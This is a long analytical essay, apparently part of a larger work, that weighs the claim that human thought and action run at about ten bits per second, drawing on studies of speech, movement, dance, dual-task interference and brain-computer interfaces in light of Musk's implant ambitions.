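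These numbers depend on prediction because a word carries fewer bits when the predictor gives it a higher probability. A word carries five bits if the predictor gave it a probability of 1 in 32, and nine if the probability was 1 in 512. A better predictor assigns higher probabilities to the words that come next, so it counts fewer bits. On average, an imperfect predictor counts more bits than the true entropy of the text, so Kamper's results are upper estimates for those recordings.

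Kamper's comparisons show the effect because they use the same recordings and change only the predictor. When words were represented by their sounds, a simple model that uses the two preceding words gave 31 bits per second, and the small language model gave 28. With ordinary spelling, the small model gave 27.5 and the larger one 25.3.

Zheng and Meister think Coupé's 39 bits per second is too high for the same reason, in that it ignores much of the redundancy in language. Coupé and colleagues predicted each syllable from only the one before it. But speaking pace seems to explain most of the difference between their estimate and Kamper's results. The audiobooks contain about 3.8 syllables per second, against six in Coupé's estimate, while Kamper's larger model gives about 6.7 bits per syllable, almost the same as Coupé's 6.5. Coupé's crude predictor may have done as well as a language model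 partly because Coupé and colleagues tested it on the same speech they had used to build it. As Kamper explains, this makes any predictor look better than it is.

Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, studied recorded conversations and also arrived at about 13 bits per second (13.21, with an average of 4.04 bits per word). They took nearly 55,000 uninterrupted stretches of twelve words and had a language model predict each word from the preceding 128 tokens, which is more than half a minute of talk. Their example is "protein", a fairly rare word that becomes easy to predict in a sentence about eating fish for its health benefits.

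Dividing one by the other gives 3.27 words per second, or 196 words per minute. Their speakers were faster than Zheng and Meister's narrator, but each word carried less information. At that speed, Zheng and Meister's figure of five bits per word would give 16 bits per second. The two estimates broadly support each other, but their exact agreement is a coincidence.

| Estimate | Pace | Information per unit | Bits per second |
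|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and Meister, narration | 160 words per minute | 5 bits per word | 13 |
| Bergey and DeDeo, conversation | 196 words per minute | 4.0 bits per word | 13.2 |
| Kamper, audiobooks, larger model | 163 words per minute | 9.3 bits per word | 25.3 |
| Kamper, audiobooks, small model | 163 words per minute | 10.3 bits per word | 28.1 |
| Coupé and colleagues, 17 languages | 6 syllables per second | 6.5 bits per syllable | 39 |

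Conversation probably has fewer bits per word than an audiobook partly because many of its words add little information. "Uh", "um" and "like" make up 6 percent of the speech Bergey and DeDeo studied, and more than a tenth of all words carry less than half a bit. Kamper's larger model also had less useful context, because it was given a sample of text from other recordings before each passage rather than the preceding pages of the same book.

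Bergey and DeDeo warn that their 13 bits per second is an average for casual talk, not a limit on speech. The rates had a standard deviation of 4.9 bits per second, so stretches at 18 were common. They expect that people often predict each other better than their model did, because people can see gestures and share a setting, which would make the true rate lower. But a listener whose attention wanders would predict worse than the model and find the words more surprising.

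Moore (2025), in *What Needs to be Known*, describes the estimates as rates for different levels of speech, with Coupé's 39 for sounds and Bergey and DeDeo's 13 for words. He also doubts that speech has a constant rate, because the rate depends on the situation and on how much effort people make. The speaker's intended message may be a further level. Kamper points out that his method measures the sequence of sounds and that the intended message is much harder to measure.

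An AI that knows its user well will predict their words better, so each word will carry fewer bits for it. The measured rate will fall even though the AI understands the user at least as well as before. A low rate in bits per second therefore doesn't always mean poor communication.

### The ratio of 100 million

Zheng and Meister contrast the ten bits per second that people use with the amount their senses could take in. They begin with a cone, one of the cells in the eye that handle color and daylight vision. A cone's voltage can vary over about 100 millivolts, with about 1 millivolt of noise, so it has roughly 100 distinguishable levels. It can change about 20 times per second. A standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel then gives

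20 × log₂(100²) ≈ 270 bits/s

The signal-to-noise ratio is squared because the formula uses power, which grows with the square of the voltage. The 6 million cones in one eye have a combined capacity of about 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister round this to a billion, divide it by the estimate of ten bits per second and get a ratio of 100 million, which Meister calls "the largest unexplained number in brain science".

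However, this ratio compares the capacity of receptors with the choices people make in a task. The cones would reach 1.6 billion bits per second only if each one received its own rapidly changing light, as if the person were watching television static. In an ordinary scene, neighboring points mostly look alike, and Zheng and Meister acknowledge that sensory cells rarely work at capacity. They also estimate that the optic nerve, which connects the eye to the brain, can carry at most about 100 million bits per second, because each of its million fibers can fire about 50 times per second at two bits per firing. Using the optic nerve's capacity instead of the cones' makes the ratio ten times smaller.

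Any system that turns rich data into a simple answer will have a large ratio of input to output. Zheng and Meister mention AlexNet, an image-recognition program that assigns a picture of 1.2 million bits to one of 1,000 categories, an output of 10 bits. Its ratio of 120,000 reflects the task its designers chose. For a similar reason, Neuralink's N1 records about 25 million times as much data as Arbaugh conveyed with it.

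AlexNet does support a different point that Zheng and Meister make. It has only 650,000 artificial neurons, about as many as a few square millimeters of cortex contain. The brain has room for a great many such networks, so it is puzzling that people can't use them to make many decisions in parallel. That puzzle is about where in the brain the serial bottleneck lies, and it would be unchanged if the ratio were a thousand times smaller.

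Zheng and Meister also consider whether people absorb much more than they can report. They find only weak evidence for photographic memory, which would be an obvious example, and note that anyone who had it would win every memory contest. They also discuss an artist who draws whole cities after a helicopter flight. Even if he had correctly placed 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, he would have taken in 10,000 bits in 45 minutes, or about 4 bits per second.

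One published case would exceed every rate in the table. A 1970 scientific report described a person who could mentally combine two patterns of 10,000 random dots seen on different days. With two minutes to study each pattern, this would require 83 bits per second. Zheng and Meister doubt the report, partly because such a remarkable result should have led to many follow-up studies, and no supporting reports have appeared.

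"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" responds to the suggestion that people absorb information unconsciously by citing an experiment on kittens. The kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, and their brains adapted to lines within about 20 degrees of vertical. Narrowing 180 degrees of possible orientations to 40 takes log₂(180/40), or about two bits, so a lasting change in the brain needn't involve much information. But this is one kind of learning in one animal, and it does little to rule out larger amounts in other kinds of learning or other animals.

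Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist who didn't work on the survey, called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories in an interview with The New York Times (2024). But he said the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk.

### A constant, an average or an order of magnitude

Ten bits per second is best understood as an order of magnitude. The rates in the survey range from 4.9 to as much as 50. People can evidently exceed ten in some tasks, and in others the task or the scoring method may keep them below what they could achieve. Isaacs-Thomas goes further than this evidence by describing ten bits per second as a strict biological limit that applies to every task.

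Zheng and Meister call ten bits per second a "ballpark number". The twelve rates in their table have a mean of about 17 and a median of about 11, taking the midpoint wherever the table gives a range. Ten is therefore not literally an average, although *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* says that they obtained it by averaging several activities. Neither figure is very informative, because the table mixes world champions with ordinary volunteers, and half-second glimpses with hours of typing.

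The survey's strength is that tasks as different as typing, aiming, memorizing and reacting to lamps give similar estimates, even though researchers measured them over many decades for unrelated reasons. If people could take in and use 1,000 bits per second, a memory champion could learn the order of a deck of cards in a quarter of a second. The fastest competitors take more than 50 times as long.

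The agreement between these rates is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because the estimates for typing, listening, reading and StarCraft all assume one bit per character or action. If the true value were two bits, all four would double. The estimates for the cube and the cards are more secure, because the number of possible arrangements can be calculated exactly and the time is measured.

### The prediction about Musk

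Zheng and Meister use the term "Musk illusion" for the belief that people have far more going on in their minds than they can express. They suggest it arises because a person could do or think any of about 1,000 things in the next second, which feels like being able to do all of them at once. But people do them one after another. This is a plausible account of how the feeling could be mistaken, but the evidence that it is mistaken has to come from the measured tasks.

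From those tasks, they predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about ten bits per second, and they conclude that he "could just use a telephone". A standard digital call carries 64,000 bits of sound per second, several thousand times the information in the words. If people had much more to say, their speaking speed would limit them long before the capacity of the phone line did.

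The ten-bit figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, so the prediction allows for some improvement. Someone who types at 10 bits per second might reach 20 or even 40 with a good enough implant, and people already reach rates in that range on some of the survey's tasks. This would be a large gain for someone who types slowly, but part of it is available without surgery because most people speak faster than they type.

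Musk's own target of 1,000 bits per second is 20 times the highest rate in the survey, and his target of a megabit per second is 20,000 times that rate. Changing the assumed entropy of English, correcting the Tetris calculation or using Coupé's figure for speech would barely change gaps that large.

The weakest step in the prediction is the one Jiang points to, which extends results from people acting through ordinary bodies to people using an implant. The cube solver comes closest to showing what a person can do without moving, but even he had to memorize the cube and then turn it. None of the twelve tasks measured a person sending each decision to a computer as soon as they made it, without memorizing or moving anything.

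## Moving the body: the objection that the brain handles far more

The survey's twelve tasks leave out most of what the body does in a day. Standing, walking and recovering from a stumble require constant adjustments that people make without noticing. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei pointed out this gap to The New York Times in 2024. In 2025 he and J. Andrew Pruszynski, another neuroscientist who studies movement, published the objection in a *Nature Neuroscience* Comment, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*.

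Sauerbrei and Pruszynski accept that the ten-bit limit appears to hold for deliberate cognition, but they deny that it holds for the unconscious control of movement. They argue that this control involves most of the neurons in the brain and spinal cord and accounts for most of a person's information throughput. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) summarizes their argument and uses the ten-bit figure only for language, reading and deliberate choice.

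As the objection shows, Zheng and Meister overstate the limit's reach when they write that it covers "motor function, perception, and cognition". Their evidence about movement comes from tasks done with the fingers or voice and from Fitts's experiments, in which participants moved a forearm between targets. None of these tasks tests balance or uses the whole body.

Zheng and Meister distinguish an "outer brain", which handles millions of sensory receptors and muscle fibers at very high information rates, from an "inner brain", which works with the few bits that matter for behavior at any moment. They estimate that a single cell in the cortex transmits about ten bits per second, the same as their figure for a whole person. Walking involves a great many cells, so both sides can accept that far more than ten bits per second passes through the nervous system. The relevant question for a merger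 is how much of that information a person controls and how much they could use to communicate.

Counting neurons doesn't answer either question, because a brain region can have many neurons and still have a low information rate. Meister told The Transmitter that the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in decisions, has about a billion neurons, and that no useful theory explains why it needs so many. An information rate for movement would be better evidence.

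### A calculation from posture

Matt Angle, who heads the implant company Paradromics, offers such a rate in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He counts 14 major joint groups: two each of shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles, plus the spine and neck. He gives each one ten possible positions and records them all ten times per second:

14 joint groups × log₂ 10 bits × 10 samples/s ≈ 465 bits/s

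Each joint contributes 3.3 bits, so one posture takes 46.5 bits to describe. The total depends heavily on how finely the observer measures. With 100 positions per joint instead of ten, the rate doubles from 465 to 930 bits per second, and sampling twice as often doubles it again. Angle notes that people can control many joints to within a degree and that the body has more than 200 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move). At ten positions each, 200 of them would give about 6,600 bits per second.

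The calculation also assumes that every position is equally likely, that each joint moves independently, and that a joint's position now does not affect where it will be a tenth of a second later. A body that moved this way would thrash about, and one knee might be straight, fully bent a tenth of a second later, and then straight again, while the other did something unrelated.

More realistic assumptions greatly reduce the total. If a joint can only stay where it is or move one position either way between samples, with all three equally likely, each sample carries 1.6 bits per joint and the total falls to 222 bits per second. If the joint stays where it is 80% of the time, the total is 129. If the 14 joints also move as four coordinated groups, roughly as arms and legs do in walking, it is 37. These cases are hypothetical, but they show how much of the 465 comes from the assumptions.

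So 465 bits per second is an upper bound on the information needed to describe posture at Angle's chosen precision. It doesn't measure how much the brain controls, because it includes noise as well as control, and random movement would score higher than ballet. Angle acknowledges that the body's mechanics rule out many combinations of joint positions. A Paradromics summary of his article omits this caveat and lists 465 bits per second under "motor control requirements".

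### Measuring a dancer

Zheng and Meister left dancing out of their survey, but more than a decade earlier computer scientists had proposed a way to define its throughput and tried it on a ballet dancer. In *Let Us Dance Just a Little Bit More*, Roos, Oulasvirta and colleagues (2011) argue that tests like Fitts's underestimate the body because they usually follow one body part and prescribe where it must land. They instead let people move however they like and then repeat the movement as exactly as they can. Their method counts only what recurs as controlled and treats the rest as noise, so a baby's complicated wriggling scores low because the baby can't repeat it.

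They attached 37 markers to a professional dancer and recorded each marker's position in three dimensions, 120 times per second. A simple model predicted every coordinate from its two previous values, so a limb that kept moving at a steady speed added no information. What remained was the unpredictable part of the movement. The researchers then compared this part across the two performances. Apart from a small statistical correction, each independent component of the movement contributes

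−(R/2) × log₂(1 − ρ²) bits/s

where R is the number of frames per second and ρ is the correlation between the unpredictable parts of the two performances. If they are unrelated, ρ is 0 and so is the rate. At 120 frames per second, a correlation of 0.5 gives 25 bits per second and a correlation of 0.9 gives 144.

The results ranged from 640 bits per second for a slow adagio to 1,653 for a sequence of large leaps. When Roos and colleagues compared performances of two different dances, the rate was close to zero or slightly negative, as it should be.

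These totals are too high, because an elbow and a wrist that move together carry some of the same information, and the method removed only part of the overlap. *Information Capacity of Full-Body Movements* (Oulasvirta, Roos and colleagues, 2013) used a better correction, which typically cut the rates to between a quarter and a half of their original values. A segment of the adagio came out at about 160 bits per second.

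Even that number depends heavily on how the movement is measured and analyzed. Adding noise equivalent to about half a millimeter at the dancer's toe could halve the rate. Software also stretched and compressed the recordings to line them up, which reduced the effect of timing errors and raised the result sevenfold for one very fast hand movement. The formula probably inflates the rate too, because it treats the unpredictable parts of successive frames as independent, while muscles respond too slowly to make 120 unrelated changes a second.

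Still, 160 bits per second is more than three times the highest rate in Zheng and Meister's survey. Oulasvirta and colleagues give 3.7 to 4.9 bits per second for selecting targets with a mouse. The dancer's result is therefore the best evidence here for Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's side. Unlike Angle's posture calculation, it comes from a real person and excludes most of the movement she couldn't control.

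But the dancer was repeating a sequence she already knew. A typist copying a manuscript doesn't choose the words either, but she reads them as she types and could copy an unfamiliar manuscript at the same rate. The closest equivalent for a dancer would be copying unfamiliar choreography as she watched it. At 160 bits per second, a minute of dance contains 9,600 bits. If the dancer had needed an hour to learn that minute, she would have learned it at 2.7 bits per second, and less if some of the detail came from her ballet training or the mechanics of her body.

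### Following a moving target

People can't rehearse their response to an unpredictable target. In *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, Lam and Zénon (2021) had eleven people use a joystick to keep a cursor on a bar that drifted from side to side on a screen. They rested their heads on a support and kept their eyes on a central cross. The bar followed a wavelike path with random noise added, and the researchers varied the noise to create four levels of predictability.

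Good tracking can come from reacting to the bar or from anticipating it, and Lam and Zénon wanted to measure only the reactions. They first estimated how long each person took to respond, which was 230 to 270 milliseconds for ten of the eleven and about 380 for the other. Then they calculated

I(cursor now; target one delay ago | cursor's earlier positions)

This is the information that the target's position one delay ago provides about the cursor's present position, beyond what the cursor's own path already provides. The target's position adds almost no information when someone is moving smoothly along a path they have predicted correctly, and more when they are correcting for a swerve of the bar.

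The rate of correction ranged from 1 to 12 bits per second and rose as the bar became less predictable. Lam and Zénon note that this appears to conflict with Hick's law, which implies a constant rate. They suggest that people put in effort where it improves their performance, and that it improves little when the target is predictable.

The top of this range is close to the survey's figure for typing, so being continuous isn't enough to raise movement above the ten-bit range. Lam and Zénon consider their estimate a lower bound, because their method can miss some kinds of dependence between target and cursor, and noise in the hand's movement lowers the result.

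However, the experiment doesn't test Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's main claim, which is about many muscles working at once without attention. Its participants deliberately followed the bar with one hand along one line. If the body made 20 separate corrections in parallel at 12 bits per second each, the total would be 240 bits per second. A direct test might involve pushing people in unpredictable directions while they stand and measuring how closely their muscles' responses match the pushes. Lam and Zénon think their method could extend to movement in more dimensions.

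The closest thing to such a test in Zheng and Meister's article uses published data from other researchers, who tethered a flying fly, rotated the scene around it and measured how hard it tried to turn. From these data, Zheng and Meister calculated a rate of 0.62 bits per second. A single neuron in the fly's visual system carries about 100 times as much information about the same kind of motion. A fly's steering is presumably about as automatic as a person's balance, so this is weak evidence that automatic control can also have a low rate. But the experiment covers only one dimension of flight, and Zheng and Meister accept that a fly moving freely may reach a higher rate.

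### Unconscious learning

In their reply on unconscious processing, Zheng and Meister answer a different objection. Critics had suggested that the thousands of images people see each day leave detailed traces in the brain, even if people can't recall them. The reply's main example is the kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose vision needed only about two bits of information to adapt.

The number is so small because the statistics of a natural scene are much the same in every part of the view, so the visual system doesn't need to learn them separately for each point. The human retina has many millions of neurons but only about 100 types, and a change to one type affects every cell of that type. Dopamine, for example, can alter connections throughout the retina at once. A few bits from the environment can therefore retune a vast number of cells. Zheng and Meister argue that the same holds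 when the visual system adapts to the colors in a scene or to how coarse its patterns are.

Zheng and Meister use the ten-bit rate to calculate a limit on how much anyone can learn. A person who absorbed ten bits per second, day and night, for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes. They concede that subconscious stimuli could conceivably shape the brain faster, but they know of no convincing proposal for how.

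This is a reasonable answer about learning the general statistics of what people see, but it does little to address the objection in Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's later Comment. Someone who regains their balance on a lurching bus uses information about the lurch and can then forget it. The two bits describe how the kittens' vision adapted, not how many corrections their legs made as they walked around the striped enclosure.

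### Slow goals and fast movements

Jiang explains how slow choices and fast movements can belong to the same system. In this account, the brain holds a simple goal, such as "make this turn" for someone solving a Rubik's cube, and updates it perhaps a few times per second. Practiced sequences of movement, circuits in the spinal cord and cerebellum, and feedback from the senses turn the goal into action. The cube also helps because its layers can only rotate in certain ways, so a slightly crooked push still produces a proper turn.

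Angle describes a carnival game with the same structure. A player sees a picture and throws a basketball into the left hoop for a cat or the right hoop for a dog. Each choice conveys one bit. To throw, the player combines sight, touch and a sense of where the arm is, while the cerebellum checks the movement against the intended one. Angle thinks this loop carries much more than ten bits per second, though he gives no measurement. Accuracy matters in the game, so a method like Fitts's would count some bits for aiming. But a player who threw twice as accurately would still be giving only one of two answers.

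Jiang also argues that the body has shaped the brain's timing. As mammals evolved, their brains grew several thousandfold in volume, yet their electrical rhythms kept similar speeds. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested that muscles may be the reason. The proteins that make muscles contract are much alike across mammals, so commands from the brain have to arrive within similar windows of time. Jiang infers that a stream of intentions running orders of magnitude faster than the body would need a kind of timing the brain never evolved for.

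This part of the argument is more speculative, because a brain could in principle settle more bits in each cycle of a rhythm without speeding the rhythm up. Jiang's account shows that a high rate of movement is compatible with a low rate of choice, but it doesn't prove that the rate of choice can't rise.

### Whether movement could carry a message

Even if Sauerbrei and Pruszynski are right that the brain controls movement at hundreds of bits per second, Musk's argument depends on people having thoughts they can't express fast enough, and the corrections that keep someone upright are not unexpressed thoughts. An implant could decode all of these corrections at a high bit rate without the user telling the AI anything more. If the AI needed data on the movements themselves, it could often get it from a camera, which is how the researchers recorded the dancer.

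A high rate for movement would also weaken Musk's complaint that fingers are too slow. If the body can produce 160 bits per second of controlled movement, muscles are probably not what holds a typist to ten. In The Transmitter, Meister likewise denies that the fingers and larynx are a tight bottleneck. Angle uses his posture calculation to argue that the mind limits the body rather than the reverse. If people act on less than 100 bits per second, he writes, a telephone modem from 1959 could transmit everything a person wanted to do. His company builds high-data-rate implants, which makes this a notable concession, but he still favors them because patients want the experience of moving and sensing, not just the result.

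A faster link could make a large difference when the movement is the task. If a dancer controlled a humanoid robot through an implant, the exact path of each limb would determine what the robot did, and all of her controlled movement would count toward the behavioral rate. The same is true of a paralyzed person who wants to move a robotic arm in their own way. Zheng and Meister propose that such a person give a robot a few spoken commands and let it work out the rest, which would be enough to get a drink but would not give the person the control over each movement that dancing requires.

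These movement signals support the bandwidth argument only if people can use them to send content they choose. Oulasvirta and colleagues describe their measure in terms of the messages a person could have sent by moving. But someone who learned 1,024 whole-body gestures and made one each second would send ten bits per second, the same as the typist. To send 160 bits per second, she would have to choose each second from 2¹⁶⁰ movements (a 49-digit number), each with a different meaning.

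She would also have to make these choices while still making her usual ones with her hands and voice. If she stopped talking whenever she signaled with her body, she would have switched channels without necessarily gaining speed. A more telling case would be someone who could operate an extra robotic arm while both hands were busy, without slowing down at either task.

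## Doing two things at once: where the limit sits in the brain

The ceiling argument works only if the limit on human throughput lies in central thought, because an implant could bypass a limit in the eyes or muscles. Researchers can locate the limit by giving people two tasks at once and finding out which stage of the work is delayed.

When two signals arrive close together and each requires its own response, the second response is delayed. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period, and many of them attribute it to a serial bottleneck, a stage of thought that handles one decision at a time. A serial stage can still be fast, since a computer with a single processor also carries out its instructions in order. The ceiling argument therefore requires evidence of how fast the stage is, as well as where it is.

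### A delay of half a second

In *Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking*, Yue, Newton and Marois (2025) gave 26 people two tasks. In one, they heard one of eight sounds and moved their eyes to the matching position on a screen. In the other, they saw one of eight colors and pressed the matching button. Each task took about 1,066 milliseconds on its own.

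In some trials people had to do both tasks, with the signals either 1,500 or 300 milliseconds apart. With the long gap, the second response came 1,072 milliseconds after its own signal, about the same as usual. With the short gap, it took 1,607 milliseconds. The first response was only 32 milliseconds slower with the short gap. The table shows the short-gap trials, with all times measured from the first signal.

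| Event | Milliseconds after the first signal |
|---|---|
| Second signal | 300 |
| First response | 1,088 |
| Second response, if the tasks did not interfere at all | 1,366 |
| Second response, as measured | 1,907 |
| Second response, if work on it began only after the first response | 2,154 |

The measured time lies between the two extremes, so the work partly overlapped. The usual explanation divides each task into seeing or hearing the signal, choosing a response, and moving. People can take in one signal while they choose a response to another, but they can't make both choices at once. If movement takes equally long in both tasks, the second choice took the 819 milliseconds between the two responses. That leaves about 250 milliseconds for perceiving and moving.

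An implant that read intended movements could save part of those 250 milliseconds. At three bits per choice, and ignoring errors, people achieved 2.8 bits per second on one task and 3.1 when they overlapped two. Even if perceiving and moving took no time, one choice every 819 milliseconds would give only 3.7 bits per second. These rates are low partly because the tasks were unfamiliar and had many options, since Yue and colleagues wanted a choosing stage long enough for a brain scanner to follow.

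### Why psychologists place the delay at choosing

The two tasks used different senses and different muscles. People's fingers were free while they chose where to look, but they still pressed the button late.

Psychologists can also make one stage harder and see whether the response slows down. Suppose the second signal is faint and takes 50 milliseconds longer to see. The response comes 50 milliseconds later after a long gap, but no later after a short one, because the person would have spent that time waiting anyway. If the choice takes 50 milliseconds longer, the response is later after either gap, because choosing starts only once the wait is over. According to *Pseudo‐mechanistic Explanations in Psychology and Cognitive Neuroscience*, hundreds of studies have used this method, and their main finding is that choosing the response is the overloaded stage.

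The brain scans are consistent with this. When a sound came 300 milliseconds after a color, activity in the hearing areas peaked about 350 milliseconds later than it did for a sound alone, so hearing itself was delayed by only about 50 milliseconds. In a network of frontal and parietal areas that is active during many kinds of demanding work, Yue and colleagues found that activity for one task followed activity for the other. They think this network and the motor areas for the eyes and hands together form the bottleneck.

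Choosing may not be the only source of delay. *Central as well as Peripheral Attentional Bottlenecks in Dual-Task Performance* (2016) notes that even tasks that require no choice can run into processing limits. An implant might help with any interference that arises close to the movement.

Some psychologists doubt that the brain has a fixed stage that handles one choice at a time. People may instead work on both choices at once and divide a limited capacity between them. This distinction matters less for a merger than for psychology, because a fixed capacity caps the total rate however people divide it. *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* (2025) describes another possibility, that people take tasks one at a time as a strategy. That would be better news for Musk, since people can change a strategy. But Yue and colleagues cite experiments in which people kept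 taking tasks one at a time even when working in parallel was more efficient and earned them more money.

In *Trial-level sequence modeling reveals hidden dynamics of dual-task interference*, den Otter, Dame and colleagues (2026) looked at individual trials instead of averages, using scalp recordings of 24 people who judged a color and then, 300 milliseconds later, the pitch of a tone. A machine-learning model estimated when each person began to perceive each signal, process it centrally and prepare a response. The estimates showed six different orders of events, and in five of them work on the tone began before the color task was finished. The mix of orders varied from person to person, and den Otter and colleagues conclude that no fixed architecture exists. However, their method estimates when each operation starts, not how long it lasts, so it can't show that two central operations ran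 at the same time. They leave that question open.

### Measuring the capacity of cognitive control

Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, tried to measure the capacity of cognitive control, the central process by which people select and prioritize information to suit a goal. Thirty people saw one, three or five arrows, each pointing left or right, and pressed a button to show which way most of them pointed. The arrows stayed on the screen for a quarter of a second to two seconds before diamond shapes replaced them.

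People were right at least 95 percent of the time when all the arrows agreed, even at the shortest exposure. When the arrows split three to two, people were right 56 percent of the time after a quarter of a second, little better than guessing, and 75 percent after two seconds.

To get from accuracy to capacity, Wu and colleagues had to assume how people find the majority. In their model, a person looking at five arrows checks three at random. If the three agree, the person has the answer. If not, they check another random three, and if the arrows disappear first, they guess. With a three-to-two split, only one of the ten possible groups of three agrees, so finding it takes ten tries on average. The capacity is then

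C = log₂(arrows checked per second)

For each person, Wu and colleagues found the value of C that best predicted accuracy across all conditions. The average was 3.45, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.12 to 3.70, which they summarize as 3 to 4 bits per second.

A value of 3.45 means about 11 arrows per second. In two seconds a person would check 22 arrows, or about 7.3 groups of three. The chance that none of those groups has three matching arrows is 0.9^7.3, or 46 percent. The person finds the answer the other 54 percent of the time and otherwise guesses. Allowing for occasional slips, the predicted accuracy is 75 percent, which is what Wu and colleagues observed. The model also wrongly predicts that a four-to-one split should be harder than a two-to-one split. People found it easier, perhaps because a single odd arrow stands out.

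The experiment's figure of 3 or 4 bits per second doesn't show that the true ceiling is below ten, because it isn't on the same scale as a behavioral rate. The formula takes the logarithm of a speed, so someone who checked arrows twice as fast would gain only one point. Between the first session and the second, the average score rose 14 percent, from 3.23 to 3.68, while arrows per second rose 37 percent. If each arrow counted as one bit, the rate would be about 11 bits per second, although many of the checks would repeat arrows the person had already seen. The experiment supports the view that central thought is slow, but it covers only one visual task. Wu and colleagues predict a similar capacity for other kinds of thought.

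### What practice changes

Schubert, Kübler and Strobach (2024) report in *A mechanism underlying improved dual-task performance after practice* that practice can reduce how much performance suffers when people do two tasks together. In their group's experiments, people pressed a key to show the position of a circle and said a number to show the pitch of a tone. Six sessions of practice made them faster at doing both, mainly because they answered the tone sooner. In a similar experiment by Schumacher and colleagues, trained people did two tasks together as efficiently as each one alone, which *Multi-tasking costs in triple-task performance despite dual-task preparation* (2025) calls "perfect time-sharing".

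Not everyone improves that much with practice. In *Individual differences effects on the psychological refractory period*, the second response still took 588 milliseconds after practice when the signals were 15 milliseconds apart, compared with 372 when they were a second apart. This delay averaged about 92 milliseconds in the half of the group with smaller delays and 338 in the other half. In *Dynamic, continuous multitasking training leads to task-specific improvements*, people judged shapes while tracking a moving object. Doing both at once lowered their accuracy by 15.6 percent before training and still lowered it by 12.8 percent afterward, and the improvement didn't carry over to other tasks.

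Psychologists disagree about why the delay disappears with practice. Some think practiced people bypass the bottleneck, while others think each choice has become so short that the two no longer overlap. Suppose practice cuts the choice about the circle to 60 milliseconds, and the tone takes 100 milliseconds longer to recognize than the circle. The person will finish choosing for the circle before they have to choose for the tone, so they will show no delay even though they still make one choice at a time.

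Schubert and colleagues think training also helps because trained people hold the instructions for both tasks in mind from the start, and so lose less time switching. They report that people who practiced two tasks together later combined them better than people who had practiced each task separately. In some experiments the advantage carried over to new tasks, which faster choices alone wouldn't explain. The advantage disappeared when the tasks were difficult, which Schubert and colleagues attribute to the limits of working memory.

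Even bypassing the limit completely would gain little at this scale. The circle and the tone each had three possibilities, so answering both conveys 3.2 bits. Someone who gave both answers perfectly in half a second would reach 6.3 bits per second, still below the typist's ten.

### Controlling an extra arm

An extra robotic arm controlled by the brain is a more direct test of a parallel channel. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent control of natural and robotic limbs through a tactile-encoded brain-computer interface*, tried this with ten people wearing scalp electrodes. Four vibrators on their arms, each standing for a command, buzzed in an unpredictable order. To give a command, a person silently counted the buzzes from one vibrator and ignored the rest. When a person is waiting for a rare signal and it arrives, the brain produces a small voltage peak about 300 milliseconds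 later, and a decoder looked for that peak.

While using the interface, participants held a tray in both hands and rolled a ball around its four corners. On the first day, the decoder picked out the right command 68 percent of the time when people did nothing else and 53 percent when they also rolled the ball. By the third day, those rates had risen to 79 and 70 percent. Jia and colleagues found no significant effect on the ball-rolling. In a demonstration, a participant used the interface to direct two robotic arms while both hands were busy.

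This is evidence that a person can use a brain interface and both hands at once, but the extra channel was very slow. The decoder needed 18 buzzes, or about seven seconds, before its first attempt. At two bits per command, even a decoder that always succeeded on its first attempt would have given less than 0.3 bits per second.

Some results also suggest that the two tasks competed. The brain's response to the chosen vibrator was about a third weaker while people rolled the ball, even on the third day, although movement can itself dampen the brain's response to touch. The remaining gap of nine percentage points in accuracy narrowly missed statistical significance, but a test of ten people could easily fail to detect a real difference. Jia and colleagues told participants to roll the ball at a steady pace rather than as fast as possible, so they may have had attention to spare. Rolling a ball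 around a tray also involves few decisions, so it hardly tests whether people can make two streams of choices at once.

Earlier experiments leave the same gap. Jia and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Penaloza and Nishio in which people used a scalp interface to make a third arm grasp while they balanced a ball, but the interface worked only as a single switch. In a study by Bashford and colleagues, people used an implanted interface while moving normally. Jia and colleagues note that using an interface and the body simultaneously was typically limited to one dimension of control.

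People can control three things at once more finely with their bodies. In *Can Training Make Three Arms Better Than Two Heads for Trimanual Coordination?*, Huang, Eden and colleagues (2023) trained people on a task that required moving three tools together. After an hour of practice spread over three days, participants did at least as well alone as with a human partner. But all three tools served one task, just as a pianist's ten fingers play one piece, and a single stream of decisions could produce this kind of coordination.

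A decisive experiment would have a person make two unrelated and demanding streams of choices at once, such as typing one message by hand while sending another through an implant. If the combined rate clearly exceeded the person's best rate on either channel alone, the implant would have opened a parallel channel.

### Proposed causes

Zheng and Meister doubt the proposal that thought is slow because the brain must average over many noisy nerve cells to get a reliable answer. They point out that single cells can be very precise. One fiber of the optic nerve can signal the arrival of a visual feature to within a millisecond, and a single cell in a monkey's cortex can tell two images apart as accurately as the whole monkey. They also find little evidence that the brain keeps many spare copies of the same cell. Noise would also be a better explanation for why a single decision is slow than for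 why two can't proceed together.

Another explanation is that the limit comes from navigation. Early animals with nervous systems used them to steer toward food and away from danger. An animal can move in only one direction at a time, so it has no use for several simultaneous decisions about where to go. Human thought may have inherited this design as a kind of movement through ideas. Zheng and Meister cite as support the parts of the cerebellum that serve thinking rather than movement, and the imaginary walks of memory champions. This plausibly explains why ancestral brains could manage with one decision at a time, but, as Zheng and Meister acknowledge, it doesn't identify what prevents a modern brain from making two.

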